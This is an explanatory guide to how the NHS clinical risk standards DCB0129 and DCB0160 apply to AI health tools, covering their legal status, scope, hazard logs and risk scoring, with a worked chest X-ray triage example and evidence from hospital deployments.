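# How NHS clinical safety standards work in practice for AI tools

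## The two standards and whom they bind

NHS England publishes two standards for managing the clinical risk of health software in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, the organisation that develops and maintains a product. DCB0160 applies to the deploying organisation, the hospital trust, GP practice or other care body that puts the product into use. Each organisation must name a clinical safety officer (CSO), a senior registered clinician trained in clinical risk, and set out in writing why the product is safe enough to use. An AI tool that drafts clinic letters goes through the same process as an electronic record system.

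Software can harm patients indirectly. If a screen shows the wrong patient's blood result, for example, even a competent doctor may give the wrong treatment. NHS Digital's *Background*, part of a guide from the agency that ran NHS technology until it merged into NHS England in 2023, traces the standards to a long-held concern about failures, flaws and unintentional misuse of digital products. Misuse is the reason there are two standards. A product that works as designed can still cause harm because of how a particular ward uses it, and the maker seldom knows the ward as well as its staff do.

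Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that drafts discharge letters from the patient's record. A doctor has stopped a patient's blood thinner, but the draft leaves this out, the GP renews the prescription and the patient bleeds. In the standards' terms, the faulty letter is the *hazard*, a potential source of harm to a patient. The *clinical risk* is the severity of the harm combined with its likelihood, here a serious bleed and the chance that such an omission leads to a prescription. A *control* is any measure that lowers the risk. The manufacturer could copy the medicines list straight from the prescribing system instead of letting the model write it, and the hospital could make a doctor check every letter. A tired doctor will still miss some faulty letters, and the risk from those is the *residual risk*. The *safety case* is the structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results,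 that the product is acceptably safe for this use in this hospital.

The people who do this work ask "what if" about each of a product's functions. NHS England's guide for general practice, *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, describes how they record each hazard, its possible clinical effect, its controls and a final assessment of the risk in a *hazard log*, which is the basis of the safety case.

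### From 2009 to the current versions

The NHS adopted the first versions in 2009 as DSCN 14/2009 and DSCN 18/2009. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 then gave them a legal footing as "information standards". They are an odd fit for this category, which the official notes to the Act, *Information standards*, illustrate with messaging requirements and rules for recording a date of birth. A method for judging whether software could endanger patients therefore has the same legal status as a data format, and the law on it has changed for reasons that have little to do with safety cases.

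The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018. DCB stands for the Data Coordination Board, which approved them. According to the directory entry, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), DCB0129 came out on 7 June 2018 and took effect on 1 July. The main change was to include medical devices, which earlier versions had excluded. The entry attributes this to the European Union's 2017 device regulation and to evidence that devices using software needed a clinical risk assessment.

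These versions were still in force when NHS England consulted on revising them in summer 2026. NHS England's supporting paper, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, says the standards have produced a mature safety profession and thousands of trained CSOs, but that AI, machine learning and ambient voice technology bring risks that the current standards "do not adequately address".

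### Which AI products fall in scope

The specification applies to any "health IT system", a term that covers any hardware or software that supplies information electronically for use in health or social care. Read literally, this includes almost every AI tool a hospital could buy.

NHS Digital's *Step by step guidance*, last edited in August 2022, uses a flowchart to set a much narrower scope. The product's development or deployment must be publicly funded, and the product must support health or adult social care, which excludes wellbeing and lifestyle apps, such as one that makes brushing your teeth fun. It must also influence the direct care of patients in real time or near real time, which excludes tools for population statistics. A product that passes these tests is in scope if it is not on the market as a medical device. If it is on the market as one, it is in scope only if it is "implemented"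 within a health IT system. For example, NHS Digital includes QRisk3, a heart disease risk calculator, when it is inside a GP's desktop software, but not a dosing algorithm inside an infusion pump. NHS Digital still "strongly" recommends the standards for products that fail the early tests.

For AI tools in publicly funded care, the two readings give different answers:

| AI tool | Specification's definition | NHS Digital's guidance |
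|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe (listens to a consultation and drafts the notes), not sold as a medical device | In | In |
| Fracture detector, sold as a medical device and built into the hospital's imaging system | In | In, as well as device law |
| Fracture detector sold as a standalone medical device | In | Out |
| Diagnostic model that a hospital builds for its own use, exempt from the device regulations | In | In |
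| Model that forecasts demand across a region for planners | Probably in | Out, but recommended |
| Wellbeing chatbot | Arguable | Out, but recommended |

The standalone device row matters most for AI because so many diagnostic products could fall into it. In NHS Digital's *Terms and definitions*, "implemented" means built into or part of a system, while "integrated" means connected with the IT network. A fracture detector that runs on its supplier's servers and sends its findings to the hospital's image archive is certainly connected. Whether the standards apply depends on whether it is also part of the imaging system, which is a matter of opinion.

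Official sources do not settle the matter. The 2018 directory entry extends DCB0129 to medical devices without any condition about where they sit. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), by a specialist at NHS England, places standalone software devices outside the standards even when the NHS uses them. The consultancy 8fold Governance, which has a commercial interest in the question, complains that organisations apply the standards to all digital health technology regardless of risk. It also points out that "real-time or near-real-time" care looks very different in an ambulance trust. This complaint about the wording is fair, but the Data Coordination Board approved the specification and the narrowing came later in web guidance, so a cautious hospital has some reason to follow the wider text. The disagreement also makes it hard to count how many products comply.

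### What "mandatory" means in law

NHS pages routinely present the standards as compulsory. NHS England's *Clinical risk management standards*, last edited in October 2024, calls compliance "mandatory" under the 2012 Act. NHS Digital's flowchart ends with "legally mandated". NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, is labelled "legally required", and so is the corresponding guide for adopters.

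The duty that Parliament wrote in 2012 was weaker. Section 250 of the Act required the health secretary, NHS England's predecessor, public bodies with health or social care functions, and private firms providing care on their behalf to "have regard to" information standards. NHS England's *Legislative changes and mandatory Information Standards* explains that providers "were not obliged to comply if there was a justification". The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that the 2012 Act attached no consequences to non-compliance. NHS England's 2026 consultation paper confirms that care bodies must still only "have regard" to DCB0129 and DCB0160. A trust therefore breaches its duty if it ignores DCB0160 for no good reason, but not if it considers the standard and departs from it for a reason it can defend.

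Manufacturers did not appear in the 2012 list, so the obligation reaches them through their customers. NHS Digital explains that requirement 2.5.1 of DCB0160 obliges the deploying organisation to ensure during procurement that both the manufacturer and the product comply with DCB0129. Compliance may also be a term of the contract. It is therefore reasonable to call DCB0129 "mandatory" for a company selling AI to the NHS, but as a condition of sale rather than a statutory duty.

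Parliament has since amended section 250 twice, and the stated reason was that too few organisations followed information standards of any kind. Karin Smyth, then a health minister, blamed "low compliance" in a Commons committee in April 2025 (Hansard, *Draft Health and Social Care Information Standards (Procedure) Regulations 2025*, 2025). The Department of Health and Social Care's impact assessment, *Health and Care Act (HCA) 2022 Section 95 Open Information Standards* (2025), put compliance at 42% among a sample of care providers and 56% among IT suppliers. Those figures are for core information standards in general, so they don't show how many organisations comply with the two safety standards.

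The first amendment, in section 95 of the *Health and Care Act 2022*, came into force on 7 July 2025. It replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", subject to waivers, and allowed standards to cover private providers registered with the Care Quality Commission, the care inspectorate. It also let the health secretary demand documents to check compliance.

Since 5 February 2026, changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 have allowed a standard to bind suppliers directly. Part 9 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 now defines a "relevant IT provider" as anyone involved in marketing, supplying or otherwise making available information technology for care in England, whether for payment or free of charge. An AI company with an NHS customer plainly fits this definition. If the health secretary reasonably suspects that a supplier is ignoring a standard that applies to it, they can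 send a notice asking it to comply and giving it at least 28 days to do so. They can also publish a statement of the suspicion, after giving the supplier a chance to respond.

The 2018 texts are still not binding rules despite these changes. Kemp (2025), in a notice for members of the diagnostics trade body BIVDA, explained that the old duty continues for existing standards until the authorities revoke them or republish them under the new powers. NHS England likewise limits the duty to comply to standards published under the amended section. In the April 2025 committee, the Conservative spokesman asked whether older standards would need revision before they became mandatory. He was thinking of the standard on accessible information for disabled people, and Smyth promised to reply later.

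The Department of Health and Social Care's consultation response, *Information standards for health and adult social care in England* (2024), set out the government's plan for each new standard to state that organisations must comply and what happens if they don't. NHS England considers it "likely" that future revisions of DCB0129 and DCB0160 will use the stronger powers. Progress across the system has been slow. HCR Law's *HealthTech regulation* (2026) found that the national list of standards looked much the same in early summer 2026 as it had in 2024. Until NHS England republishes the two safety standards, an AI supplier's obligation to follow DCB0129 comes from its customers and their contracts.

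### Medical device law, ISO 14971 and DTAC

Under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates these devices, and their manufacturers use the international standard ISO 14971 to manage risk. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) are the NHS's baseline questionnaire for digital products, covering clinical safety among other subjects.

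The fracture detector inside the imaging system helps to diagnose, so it is a device, and its maker keeps an ISO 14971 risk file. It is also part of a health IT system, so the maker needs a DCB0129 safety case and the hospital needs a DCB0160 one. The buyer will probably ask for a completed DTAC form too. The clinical safety questions in the first version of that form, *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria for Health and Social Care (DTAC)* (2021), are based on DCB0129 and repeat the specification's wide definition of a health IT system. A supplier that is exempt from DCB0129 under the flowchart could therefore still have to answer questions based on it when selling its product.

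Shahidipour says that complying with DCB0129 does not duplicate the work for ISO 14971, although much of the analysis carries over and a manufacturer may keep one combined set of documents. ISO 14971 covers risks to users as well as patients, while the DCB standards cover only risks to patients. ISO 14971 also requires suitable clinical expertise but no CSO. The most important difference for a hospital is what the manufacturer must share. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer keeps the risk file and has to disclose only the residual risks, in the labelling or instructions. Under DCB0129, it must give the deploying organisation the safety case report and details of any controls it expects the hospital to carry out.

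Device approval also leaves questions about local use unanswered. Evidence that the detector finds fractures accurately does not settle who looks at a flagged scan overnight, or what the emergency department does when the link to the archive fails. DCB0160 covers these questions, but ISO 14971, which is written mainly for manufacturers, has no equivalent. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, which sets rules for suppliers of primary care systems, requires a supplier to declare in its safety case report whether the product is a medical device, but NHS England's safety group does not assess whether the product meets the MHRA's requirements.

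This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of scope. The night shift and the failed link are as much of a problem when the detector is a standalone device, but according to Shahidipour, neither DCB standard applies then. The hospital could have an approved product and no formal duty to write a safety case for using it. Shahidipour advises hospitals buying software devices to ask the manufacturer for the residual risks. For devices connected to a hospital network, NHS Digital suggests that the hospital consider another international standard, ISO/IEC 80001-1, which covers the risks of the connection.

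## How a manufacturer builds a safety case for an AI product

DCB0129 sets out the work in a fixed order. The manufacturer plans how it will manage risk, defines what the product is for, looks for hazards, scores them, adds controls, scores the hazards again and writes up the result before release. It then keeps the documents up to date until it withdraws the product. The specification lists what the manufacturer must do, and separate implementation guidance suggests ways to do it. NHS England says that how to meet each requirement is "the responsibility of the user".

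Few AI suppliers, if any, have published their safety documents, so the best public examples of the method are three documents that don't concern AI products. Two are safety reports on record standards, which are agreed sets of headings for patient records. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* (2018), from NHS Digital and the Professional Record Standards Body (PRSB), covers child health records, and PRSB's *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) covers referral letters. The third, the *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023), is from Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys (TEWV), a mental health trust. It follows DCB0160, whose stages largely match those of DCB0129.

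### The plan and the intended use

NHS England tells developers to begin clinical risk management at the earliest stage of development and to plan for maintenance and decommissioning. The clinical risk management plan describes the product and its use, names the people involved, and explains how they will check the controls and how much risk the manufacturer will accept. The manufacturer produces this plan and all the later documents, and keeps them in a clinical risk management file. Its CSO approves the plan, the hazard log and the safety case report, and senior management must provide the people and the money.

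The person who writes a safety case can also be the one who approves it. At TEWV, the CSO writes the hazard log and the safety case report, then approves them together with the trust's chief clinical information officer. Trust committees also have to agree. A small AI company may have nobody in an equivalent role to give a second opinion.

Much of the safety case for an AI product depends on how the manufacturer defines its intended use. For example, a tool might sort chest X-rays by urgency for a human reader who examines every one. If it misses a cancer, the reader will get to that X-ray later but may still find the cancer. If the tool is instead meant to pick out X-rays that nobody needs to read, the same miss may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms. The manufacturer would need a different safety case for each use, even if the model were identical.

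### Finding and describing hazards

The manufacturer must look for known and foreseeable hazards in both normal and fault conditions. Normal conditions matter a great deal for AI, because a tool that detects 90% of cancers misses the other 10% even when it is working normally. A team that considers only software faults will overlook the tool's main hazard.

TEWV uses the Structured What-If Technique. The CSO sends participants a list of guidewords before a workshop, where the group divides the clinical process into tasks and tests each guideword against each task. For the X-ray tool, someone considering "late" might ask what happens to the reading queue when the supplier's server goes down, and someone considering "wrong" might identify the risk of a result being attached to another patient's image. The trust invites clinicians, IT staff, patients or carers, and the manufacturer, which demonstrates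 the product. If the technique doesn't suit the product, the CSO can use another, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail and what would follow.

These workshops can be small. NHS Digital and PRSB held a three-hour video call with five people, including a GP, a paediatrician and a safety engineer. PRSB held a 90-minute session with three GPs, although it had also consulted more widely through a larger workshop and an online survey.

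*A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) argues that people don't understand the concept of a hazard well, and that their descriptions rarely capture what could happen to the patient. White, who was NHS Digital's business lead for DCB0129, proposed describing each hazard as a harm scenario at a particular point in the patient's care, with a credible outcome. Instead of "false negative", a manufacturer would write "the tool does not flag a visible cancer, the reader misses it too, and treatment starts late", which also shows where a control could go.

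Habli, White and colleagues reached a similar view of digital products in general in *What is the safety case for health IT?* (2018). They praised the standards for being systematic and involving clinicians, but wanted deeper and clearer hazard analysis and more support from organisations. They based this on three workshops with 34 clinical and engineering participants, which is enough to identify common problems but not to estimate how common they are.

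### Scoring the risk

The team gives each hazard a severity and a likelihood and reads the risk off a matrix. NHS Digital and PRSB reproduce the usual scales. Severity depends on the harm and on whether it affects one patient or several:

| Severity | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | – | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery |
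| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury without early recovery | Severe injury with early recovery; severe psychological trauma |
| Considerable | Severe injury with early recovery; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury without early recovery; significant psychological trauma |
| Significant | Minor injury without early recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with early recovery; minor upset or inconvenience |
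| Minor | Minor injury with early recovery; minor upset or inconvenience | – |

Likelihood means the likelihood of the harm, not of the software error. The matrix combines the two:

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (certain or almost certain) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High (expected in most cases) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium (possible) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
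| Low (will not happen on most occasions) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low (negligible) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A score of 1 needs no further action. A score of 2 is acceptable if further risk reduction is impractical or its cost would outweigh the benefit. A score of 3 is undesirable, and the manufacturer may accept it only if further reduction is impractical. At 4, the manufacturer must eliminate the hazard or add controls, and a score of 5 is unacceptable. A hazard that could kill several patients scores at least 3, however unlikely it is.

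The plan must state which risks are acceptable, but the scales for scoring them are only guidance, so organisations may set their own criteria. TEWV bases its criteria on the trust's own policy for acceptable risk. PRSB uses the same matrix as the child health report, but it counts a patient's experience of care as a consequence and gives identical instructions for scores 4 and 5. A buyer comparing two suppliers' scores therefore needs to see the criteria each supplier used.

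Severity ratings also leave room for judgement. TEWV's procedure notes that almost any hazard in health software could in theory lead to death, so it bases the rating on the typical outcome. This is sensible, since otherwise every hazard would get much the same rating, but it requires someone to know what the typical outcome is.

### An illustrative example: the missed cancer

*The product and figures in this example are invented.* An AI tool sorts 1,000 chest X-rays a week at one hospital and moves the suspicious ones to the front of the queue. A human reader eventually examines all of them. Ten of the 1,000 show cancer. The tool flags nine and misses one, which makes 52 misses a year. If the reader catches 80% of those, the tool and the reader together miss about 10 cancers a year.

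PRSB's hazard log has columns for the hazard, its causes, its effect on patients, the first rating, assumptions, mitigation, the revised rating, and actions and approvals. The manufacturer's row for the missed cancer might look like this, with the evidence for each entry alongside:

| Field | Entry | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Tool does not flag a visible cancer and treatment starts late | Workshop record; errors found in testing |
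| Causes | Small or unusual tumour; poor image; detection threshold too high | Analysis of the cancers missed in testing |
| Effect on patient | Cancer advances before anyone finds it | Studies of delayed diagnosis |
| Severity | Major: one patient dies or suffers permanent incapacity | Usual length of the delay and its effect on survival |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium: 1 cancer in 10 | Test on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data, with later scans or biopsies confirming the cancers |
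| **Initial risk** | **3** | Matrix and criteria in the plan |
| Control | A trained reader examines every unflagged X-ray | Hospital's written procedure; training records; audit |
| Likelihood after controls | Low: 1 cancer in 50 | Study of readers examining X-rays that the tool failed to flag |
| **Residual risk** | **3** | Argument that further reduction is impractical |
| Approval | CSO, with date and product version | Signed record |

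For simplicity, the row counts every missed cancer as a serious harm. The delay would harm only some patients, so the manufacturer would need evidence on how many.

The reader prevents four-fifths of the misses, but the score doesn't move, because both "medium" and "low" give a 3 when the severity is major. The likelihood categories are also only words, with no frequencies attached, and the row had to count the misses against something. It used patients with cancer. Counting against X-rays or years would have been just as defensible, and reasonable readings of the categories then give quite different results:

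| Misses counted against | Before the reader | After the reader |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1 in 1,000, low: **3** | 1 in 5,000, very low: **2** |
| Patients with cancer | 1 in 10, medium: **3** | 1 in 50, low: **3** |
| A year at one hospital | 52, very high: **5** | About 10, very high: **5** |

The manufacturer can probably release the product without much further argument on the first count, but the risk is unacceptable on the last, even though the tool and the patients are the same in each case. A careful manufacturer would therefore set the unit in its plan before seeing any results.

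The "before" score is also a problem because hazard logs differ enormously in what they count as "existing controls", according to *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025) by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people in the standards. The guidance describes these controls as measures that are "currently in place and will remain in place post implementation". Safehand objects that, under this description, a new control becomes an existing one as soon as someone introduces it and should then lower the initial risk, when common sense suggests it should lower the residual risk. Safehand counts ordinary professional practice as existing and everything added for the product as additional, and TEWV does much the same.

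Radiologists were reading chest X-rays before the tool arrived, so by Safehand's convention their reading belongs in the initial score, and the manufacturer can't present it as an improvement. This holds only if the reading "will remain in place". If the hospital bought the tool to save radiologists' time and they stopped reading the unflagged X-rays, the control would disappear and all 52 misses would get through.

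The manufacturer also needs to support these percentages with more than a single figure. Suppose it tested the tool on 100 cancers and the tool flagged 90. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 83% to 94%, so between 6 and 18 cancers a year could get past both the tool and the reader. It is harder to establish that readers would catch 80% of the cancers the tool misses. A radiologist's general accuracy isn't enough evidence, because those cancers may also be the hardest for a person to see, and a reader who trusts the tool may look less carefully at an X-ray it hasn't flagged. If readers caught only half of the misses, 26 cancers a year would get through.

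A faulty update could switch off flagging for a week and harm several patients at once, which makes the severity catastrophic. The risk is 4 if the likelihood is low and 3 if it is very low. This failure therefore needs its own row, with controls such as a test before each update and an alarm when the number of flags drops.

### Checking controls and judging what remains

TEWV traces each control to evidence that it exists, such as a configuration decision, a test script, training material or an operating procedure. It separately uses testing and monitoring to try to establish whether the control works. Existence and effectiveness are easy to confuse when the control is a person. For example, a signed training record shows that a radiologist attended the training, but it is not evidence for the 80% figure.

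NHS Digital and PRSB's report shows how loosely teams can score human controls. It lowers the risk score for treating the wrong patient from 4 to 3 because of NHS numbers, a link to the national demographics service and encouragement for clinicians to use it. These measures are reasonable, but the report's summary of controls doesn't estimate how much any of them reduces the likelihood. That may be forgivable for a record standard, but an AI supplier has test results, and a buyer can expect to see them next to the score.

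New controls can create new hazards, so TEWV assesses them too. Suppose the X-ray tool wrongly flags 10% of the 990 healthy X-rays, which puts 99 false alarms in the urgent queue alongside the nine cancers. The manufacturer could lower the detection threshold to catch more cancers, but if that doubled the false alarms, the urgent queue would hold more than 200 X-rays and the patients with cancer would wait longer.

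A manufacturer must argue that it can't practicably do more about any hazard with a residual score of 3. NHS Digital and PRSB had three such hazards. For two of them, they argued that nothing could reduce the severity and that the likelihood was already as low as possible. For the third, services failing to adopt the record standard, they said that only a new law would help and that this was impractical. The maker of the X-ray tool could make the same argument about severity, since a missed cancer is as serious as ever. The argument about likelihood would be harder, because the company would have to explain why it hadn't retrained the model, changed the threshold or required a second reader.

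If a risk is still unacceptable after every practicable measure has been taken, the standards allow an analysis of clinical risk against benefit. TEWV expects to need this only in exceptional circumstances, and sends such cases to senior management. The tool's benefits count mainly in this analysis, because the matrix scores only harm. The 468 cancers a year that the tool moves up the queue therefore do not change the risk score of 3. The matrix also does not compare the tool with the service it replaces. PRSB suggested such a comparison for its record standard, expecting developers to reach a score of 2 "or better than human transcription alone". For diagnostic AI, the equivalent comparison would be with the number of cancers the hospital missed before it had the tool.

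### The safety case report and release

The safety case report sets out the safety case as it stands at a given point, such as release. TEWV's minimum contents are a good guide to what a manufacturer's report should hold as well:

- the scope and date of the assessment, the product and its configuration, and the name of the CSO
- the hazards and their scores, with a summary of the notable ones and their common themes
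- how the team checked that key controls were present
- the overall residual risk, and whether it is acceptable
- the result of a final review, and any recommendations to senior management

For AI, "configuration" has to include the model version and the detection threshold, because the 90% figure applies only to that combination. The manufacturer might argue that the X-ray tool is acceptably safe for adult chest X-rays in hospitals where a trained reader examines every image. The test results would support the part of that claim about the tool, but the manufacturer would also need the reader study to support the part about the trained reader, which technical testing cannot do.

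Before release, the team checks that it has finished the planned work, identified the foreseeable hazards, gathered evidence for the controls and arranged monitoring. The report then goes to the hospital. In this example, the hospital must provide the most important control, the human reader, and rescore the hazard for its own staff and patients.

### Changes, components and incidents

DCB0129 still applies after release and sets requirements for monitoring and modifying the product. The TEWV trust, for example, updates its plan after any major change or incident and reviews it yearly. It also refreshes any safety case that has gone 12 months without an update. A manufacturer that retrains its model must also repeat the tests behind the 90% figure, consider whether the new version makes different mistakes, revise the hazard log and get its CSO's approval again.

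This is slow work for a company that releases software every few weeks. NHS England acknowledges that developers have moved from building a product in one sequence to improving it in short cycles. In its 2026 consultation, it asked whether the standards should accommodate this way of working and whether the required safety documents need revision.

The manufacturer should also review the hazard log after incidents. If a hospital reports three missed cancers in a month when the estimate in the log was fewer than one, either the tool is doing worse than in testing, the readers are catching fewer of its misses, or the difference is due to chance. The manufacturer can investigate this only if the hospital tells it how many X-rays the tool sorted and how many cancers were found later.

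Many AI products depend on software from other companies. A scribe, for example, may send its transcript to a general-purpose language model. TEWV's procedure says that the suppliers of such components are unlikely to have assessed them for use in health care, and that a manufacturer following DCB0129 must include them in its own analysis. A change to the outside model can alter the product even when the manufacturer's own code stays the same. The contract with the supplier needs to guarantee advance notice of changes, so that the manufacturer learns of them before doctors do.

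### What suppliers publish

NHS England says any health organisation considering a product can ask for the manufacturer's DCB0129 documents and should receive them, but patients and researchers have no such arrangement. In 2018 Habli and colleagues found a lack of public examples of credible safety cases for health software of any kind, and little seems to have changed for AI. Outsiders therefore can't compare how two suppliers scored the same hazard, and new suppliers have few good examples to learn from.

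Most public examples of safety cases come from NHS bodies and concern standards or technical guides. For example, NHS Digital's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* covers a guide to connecting decision-support software. The report leaves the risks of building and using that software to manufacturers and health organisations.

PRSB's referral report is the fullest of the examples here, and its visible faults make it useful. It describes 34 hazards, with a residual score for each, and includes a clause-by-clause table of compliance with DCB0129. But the entry for a referral sent to the wrong department repeats the cause given for a delayed referral. Many of the controls are described only as "mitigated by system design", with no feature named. One summary lists seven general and mental health hazards with a residual score of 3, but the individual entries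 show eight. The compliance table is introduced as part of a different project, on emergency care discharge summaries. Two reviewers and NHS Digital's safety group had looked at the document before its release.

The report also transfers nine hazards to whoever builds or installs the software. Two score 5, the "unacceptable" level, including the risk that a prescribing system fails to recognise an allergy because someone recorded it as a diagnosis. PRSB could fairly defend the transfer by saying that it doesn't make prescribing systems. An AI supplier could likewise list "clinician checks the output" as a control and leave the hospital to make it work, so a buyer should read the list of transferred hazards before the summary.

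The closest public document to an AI supplier's safety case may be the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, from the regulator's programme for testing AI medical devices. In it, participating companies report on tests they ran and analysed themselves, with MHRA advice on the approach. Their reports address regulatory questions that the MHRA helped to frame, so they can provide evidence for a safety case but do not replace one.

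## What a hospital must do before and after it switches a product on

A hospital that buys the X-ray tool receives the manufacturer's safety case report and a list of controls that only the hospital can provide. DCB0160 requires the hospital to make its own assessment before the tool goes live and to keep it up to date through use, maintenance and decommissioning. According to NHS England's guide for adopters, a hospital should adopt only products that meet the standards.

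Much of the evidence on how this works in practice comes from two studies of chest imaging. In 2023, NHS England set up the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to regional groups of hospitals, known as imaging networks, to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in 66 of England's 124 acute trusts. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) covers ten of the 12 networks between March and September 2024, and six trusts in depth. It draws on 51 interviews, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five trusts. Ramsay and colleagues read patient safety risk assessments and watched staff review one, but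 neither team judged the quality of the trusts' safety cases.

### Examining the manufacturer's safety case

The hospital should ask for the hazard log as well as the safety case report, because a summary may leave out the reasoning behind a score. For the X-ray tool, the hospital's CSO would want to know which patients and X-ray machines the supplier tested it on, at what detection threshold, and why the supplier expects readers to catch 80% of the cancers that the tool misses. If the supplier tested the tool only on patients referred by their GP, the hospital can infer little from the 90% detection rate about how well it works for frail inpatients X-rayed in bed. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) includes questions to ask about a tool and possible technical requirements for its supplier.

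Buyers in the Diagnostic Fund programme struggled with this kind of reading. Each network received between four and nine bids. Some panel members told Ramsay and colleagues that they had too much documentation, much of it too technical, and others doubted they could tell the bids apart. They also said that suppliers had done little to tailor their bids to local IT systems. Some networks responded by asking each member to score only their own subject. These panels were choosing a supplier, not assessing clinical risk, but a CSO has a similar amount of documentation to read and can't divide it by subject as easily, because the risk of a missed cancer depends on the radiologists, the IT and the training together.

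### Finding local hazards

The hospital then looks for hazards that the manufacturer could not have known about. Shahidipour's examples are changes to workflow, user training and integration with other systems. For the X-ray tool, a workshop of radiologists, radiographers and IT staff might produce entries like these:

| Area | What could go wrong | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Urgent X-rays keep arriving and the unflagged ones wait for weeks | A maximum wait for every X-ray |
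| Integration | The imaging system attaches a result to the wrong patient | Tests with dummy patients before go-live |
| Training | A locum assumes that "no flag" means "no cancer" | Access for trained staff only |
| Staffing | An outside company reads the weekend X-rays and can't see the flags | The same reading rules in its contract |
| Downtime | The link fails, and an unprocessed X-ray looks the same as one with no findings | A visible "not processed" label |

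The downtime entry is easy to overlook. Everyone will notice if the tool fails completely, but a partial failure may leave a few dozen X-rays in the ordinary queue with no sign that the tool never analysed them.

### Why each hospital needs its own assessment

The networks in the Diagnostic Fund programme chose tools from only two suppliers, but they planned to use them so differently that a safety case for one network's arrangement would miss important hazards in another's. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the same research, found that three networks intended to analyse all chest images, while others set minimum ages ranging from 16 to 40. In seven networks, radiologists and radiographers would review the scans. In one, other doctors and nurse practitioners would too. Five networks wanted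 the AI to spot misplaced feeding or breathing tubes, a use in which an hour's downtime could matter far more than it would for a routine GP referral.

NHS England takes the same position in its guide for general practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some online triage products had a national risk assessment, but each practice still had to understand the risks and put its own controls in place. The guide allows regional bodies to help, but the practice remains responsible.

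Some of the repetition in hospitals had more to do with administration than with patients. Trusts had their own committees and templates, and many were unwilling or unable to process another organisation's forms, so staff had to redo the paperwork for each trust. A network could avoid much of this by sharing one review of the manufacturer's documents and one starting list of hazards. Each trust would still need to score those hazards for its own patients, staff and systems.

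### Testing the tool on local X-rays

The hospital can check the supplier's 90% before go-live by running the tool on old X-rays. Ten weeks of X-rays would include about 100 from patients with cancer. The X-rays should be at least a year old, because some cancers that readers missed at the time will have been diagnosed only months later.

Suppose the tool flags 80 of the 100. (These local figures are invented, like the supplier's.) The 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so the supplier's figure is probably too high for this hospital. A smaller test might not show this. If the tool flagged 24 of 30 cancers, also 80%, the interval would run from about 63% to just over 90%.

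Researchers have run tests of this kind on NHS patients. Pettit, Ryan and colleagues assessed a chest X-ray tool from the company Annalise AI before its clinical use, although three of the five authors worked for the company. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, Maiter, Hocking and colleagues (2023), a team based in Sheffield, tested software on past X-rays from a UK population. A supplier can help with the technical work, but the hospital should choose the X-rays and withhold the diagnoses from the supplier. It should also leave out any images it has given the supplier to train the tool for local use. Ramsay and colleagues list such training among the possible steps before deployment.

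The hospital sees 520 cancers a year, so a tool that flags 80% of them misses 104. How many of those get through depends on the readers:

| | Tool misses per year | Readers catch | Cancers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's estimate | 52 | 80% | About 10 |
| After the local test | 104 | 80% | About 21 |
| If readers also come to rely on the tool | 104 | 60% | **About 42** |

Either change alone would double the supplier's estimate, and both together would quadruple it. The test on old X-rays reveals only the tool's weaker performance, because the readers have not yet used the tool.

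The risk score may not reflect either problem. Among patients with cancer, the residual risk rises from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 12, but the score is still 3, as it was for the manufacturer with and without the reader. A committee that looks only at the scores would see no difference between 10 missed cancers and 42, so the CSO should also put the numbers in the safety case report.

### Controls and training

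The networks' main safeguard was to have a person make every decision. Readers had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's result, and their interpretation took precedence. This is a sensible way to limit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. However, eight of the ten networks also planned to use AI to sort patients by priority, and one labelled scans "critical", "high" or "standard". A radiologist who opens a "standard" X-ray already has a good idea of what the AI found. The hospital could hide the label once the X-ray is open, but the reader may still guess the label from the X-ray's place in the queue.

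Eight networks planned to train "super users", who would then teach their colleagues. At one site, the hazard assessment found that untrained staff could open the AI results because the diagnostic system did not control access for individual users. The site decided to keep a formal training log. Staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and the users change more often. Other sites restricted the AI to IT systems that only trained staff could use.

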